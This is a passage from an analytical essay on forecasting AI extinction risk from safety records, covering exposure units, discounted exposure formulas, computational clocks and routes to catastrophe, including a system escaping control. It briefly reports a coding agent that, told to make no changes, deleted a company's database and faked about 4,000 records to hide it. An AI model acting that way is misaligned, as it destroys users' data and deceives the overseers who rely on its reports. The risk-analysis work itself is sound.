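Suppose ten models have each handled a billion requests without a catastrophe. If every request carries its own small risk, the upper bound on an eleventh model's risk of catastrophe depends on how much people use it. The bound is 0.00003% for a thousand requests and 95% for ten billion. Suppose instead that a fatal flaw, if a model has one, affects every copy and appears within the first few requests. The record then contains ten trials rather than ten billion, and the bound for the next model is 26% however many requests it handles.

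Testing a new model on a small number of requests protects well if each request carries a separate risk. But if the danger is a shared flaw that could cause damage almost at once, a small test is nearly as dangerous as a full release.

Nuclear insurers had little data to work with, but Trout and colleagues say they priced accidents accurately by the 1970s, helped by engineers who inspected the plants. They recommend similar testing for AI, using realistic trials to estimate how often a system fails and deliberate attacks to find out how severe its failures can be. This gives forecasters evidence about the current system without assuming that it is as safe as earlier ones. But no test can safely continue until it causes extinction, so testers can only look for failures that might lead to it.

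### Does exposure to weak systems count?

The main objection to all these records is that the technology keeps changing. A chess program from 1997 could not have killed everyone, so its years of harmless use are no evidence about a system that could. On this view, AI's exposure should be counted from the first system capable of causing extinction. If no such system exists yet, the exposure is zero and the record gives no upper bound on the risk.

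Recent measurements show how quickly AI systems change. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about five hours on software tasks for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor, released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for the newer model was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours.

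METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). By then the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The length of these tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

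These figures apply mainly to software tasks with checkable answers. Faisal notes that models still fell short of people on open-ended work that requires judgment. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated since 2024 but cautioned that this might not hold outside programming and mathematics. A tenfold longer time horizon does not mean ten times the danger, and some dangers may depend on abilities that these tests do not measure.

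People's exposure to a new danger can also begin with a single release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser. Trout and colleagues point out that such a model can change the risks people face without malfunctioning. The years people spent using earlier chatbots are very weak evidence of safety from attacks that require this ability.

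However, successive versions of AI have a lot in common. Developers often reuse training methods, safeguards and staff, and some faults appear in weaker systems first. In one case described by Trout and colleagues, a coding agent that had been told not to make any changes deleted a company's database and faked about 4,000 records to cover it up. A far more powerful system might fail in a similar way with much worse results, so experience with the weaker system provides some evidence about the stronger one. It is better evidence about whether AI systems follow instructions than about whether people could survive a powerful one that did not.

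### Discounting old exposure

A forecaster who accepts this reply can count old exposure at less than full weight. Let u(s) be the amount of use s years ago and H the half-life, the age at which a year of experience counts for half as much as the present. For a record of T years, the effective exposure is

E = ∫ u(s) × 2^(−s/H) ds, for s from 0 to T,

and the 95% upper bound on the rate is 2.996/E. If the unit is a calendar year, u(s) is always 1, and the formula becomes

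E = (H/ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/H)).

However long the record, E can never exceed H/ln 2, or about 1.44 times the half-life.

| Half-life of past experience | Effective years since 1956 | 95% upper bound, next year |
|---|---|---|
| No discount | 70 | 4.2% |
| 20 years | 26 | 11% |
| 5 years | 7.2 | 34% |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 87% |
| 3.6 months | 0.43 | 99.9% |

The last row uses METR's doubling time as the half-life. This probably discounts older experience too steeply, because experience with a model would become half as relevant whenever the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles. Nobody has measured the right half-life for dangerous failures, so a forecaster has to choose one and justify it.

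The table also treats the coming year as no more dangerous than the present. If last year's systems deserve less weight because systems are becoming more dangerous, next year's should have more than full weight. Applying the one-year half-life to future years as well as past ones raises the bound for that half-life from 87% to 95%.

Discounting older exposure has much less effect when the unit is use rather than calendar years. A half-life of one year removes 98% of the calendar record but only about a third of accumulated use, because most use is recent. The changing-capability objection is therefore much stronger against calendar years than against tokens or agent-hours. But most use is recent because use is growing rapidly, and that growth also makes past use small compared with future use.

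### Converting clock years into computational years

Freitas-Groff used computation as a clock to compare AI with an older case. About half of large land animal species died out after humans arrived, over many thousands of years. If AI acted no faster than early humans, the comparison would imply almost no extinctions in its first ten years, but AI might act much faster.

To allow for this, Freitas-Groff used Cotra's earlier figures for the brain and historical population data to estimate how many computations all human brains together had performed by the time of those extinctions. Freitas-Groff then used Cotra's forecast of when superhuman AI would arrive and how much computing it would have used to estimate a 24.7% chance that, within ten years of the AI's arrival, the computing available would grow by at least as much as humans had performed. The estimated chance within fifty years was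 100%.

Freitas-Groff gave the two clocks equal weight:

| Clock | Share of species lost in 10 years | Share lost in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 0% | 0% |
| Computational years | 12% | 50% |
| Equal weight on each | 6% | 25% |

Freitas-Groff also calculated much lower results by dividing the human figure among all great apes or all primates, because the other species had not caused such extinctions.

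Using the computational clock means assuming that a computation in a brain is equivalent to one in a computer, and that the number of species lost depends on the amount of computation rather than on the time available for hunting, migration or disease. In the conversion, AI either reaches the human total and causes the same share of extinctions, or causes none. Freitas-Groff kept half the weight on ordinary time because an AI might need real time to persuade or kill large numbers of people.

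If AI's exposure should be measured in computation, its own safety record is even shorter than 70 years, because the early decades had so little computing that they add almost nothing. The next ten years could contain as much computation as tens of thousands of years of human history.

### The unit depends on the route to catastrophe

Someone who wants to choose among these units has to say how AI might cause extinction. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that this is the main difficulty in estimating the risk, because nobody has yet imagined many of the possible harms. They start from a standard insurance model in which the total loss by time t is

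X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of harmful events so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. Counting past events helps estimate N but says little about the losses from an event that has never happened.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate their probability and cost. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. A detailed scenario also helps us choose a unit, because it identifies the step at which the disaster could begin.

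Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. The decisive route is an abrupt event, such as an uncontrollable system taking over. In the accumulative route, many smaller harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and the loss of trust in institutions, weaken society until a further shock causes irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh counts permanent collapse as existential, as well as extinction, so the accumulative route would need a further step to kill everyone.

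| Route to extinction | Unit that fits | AI's exposure so far |
|---|---|---|
| A powerful system escapes control soon after someone starts it | A system above a certain level of capability | Very little, perhaps none |
| Someone uses a model to make a weapon | A year of one person's access to a capable enough model | Starts with the first such model |
| An agent makes a fatal error during ordinary work | An agent-hour or a completed task | Mostly from the past year or so |
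| Many smaller harms weaken society | Accumulated harm, less whatever society has repaired | All harm that has not been repaired |

The first row describes a step risk, and the next two describe something closer to state risks. Any of the three could lead to a decisive catastrophe. Interactions between agents would need another unit. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If danger arises when two agents interact, exposure could therefore grow even faster than use.

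The accumulative route does not fit the constant-hazard formula, because accumulating harm may leave society weaker after 70 years of AI than it was at the start. Society's survival shows only that the damage has not yet reached the breaking point, and Kasirzadeh does not estimate where that point lies.

A rise in lawsuits and false information is weak evidence about the risk of a sudden takeover, but on the accumulative route those incidents are part of the cause, so their total matters more than the rate per use. In Trout and colleagues' index, incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% in two years, while the number of incidents nearly quadrupled.
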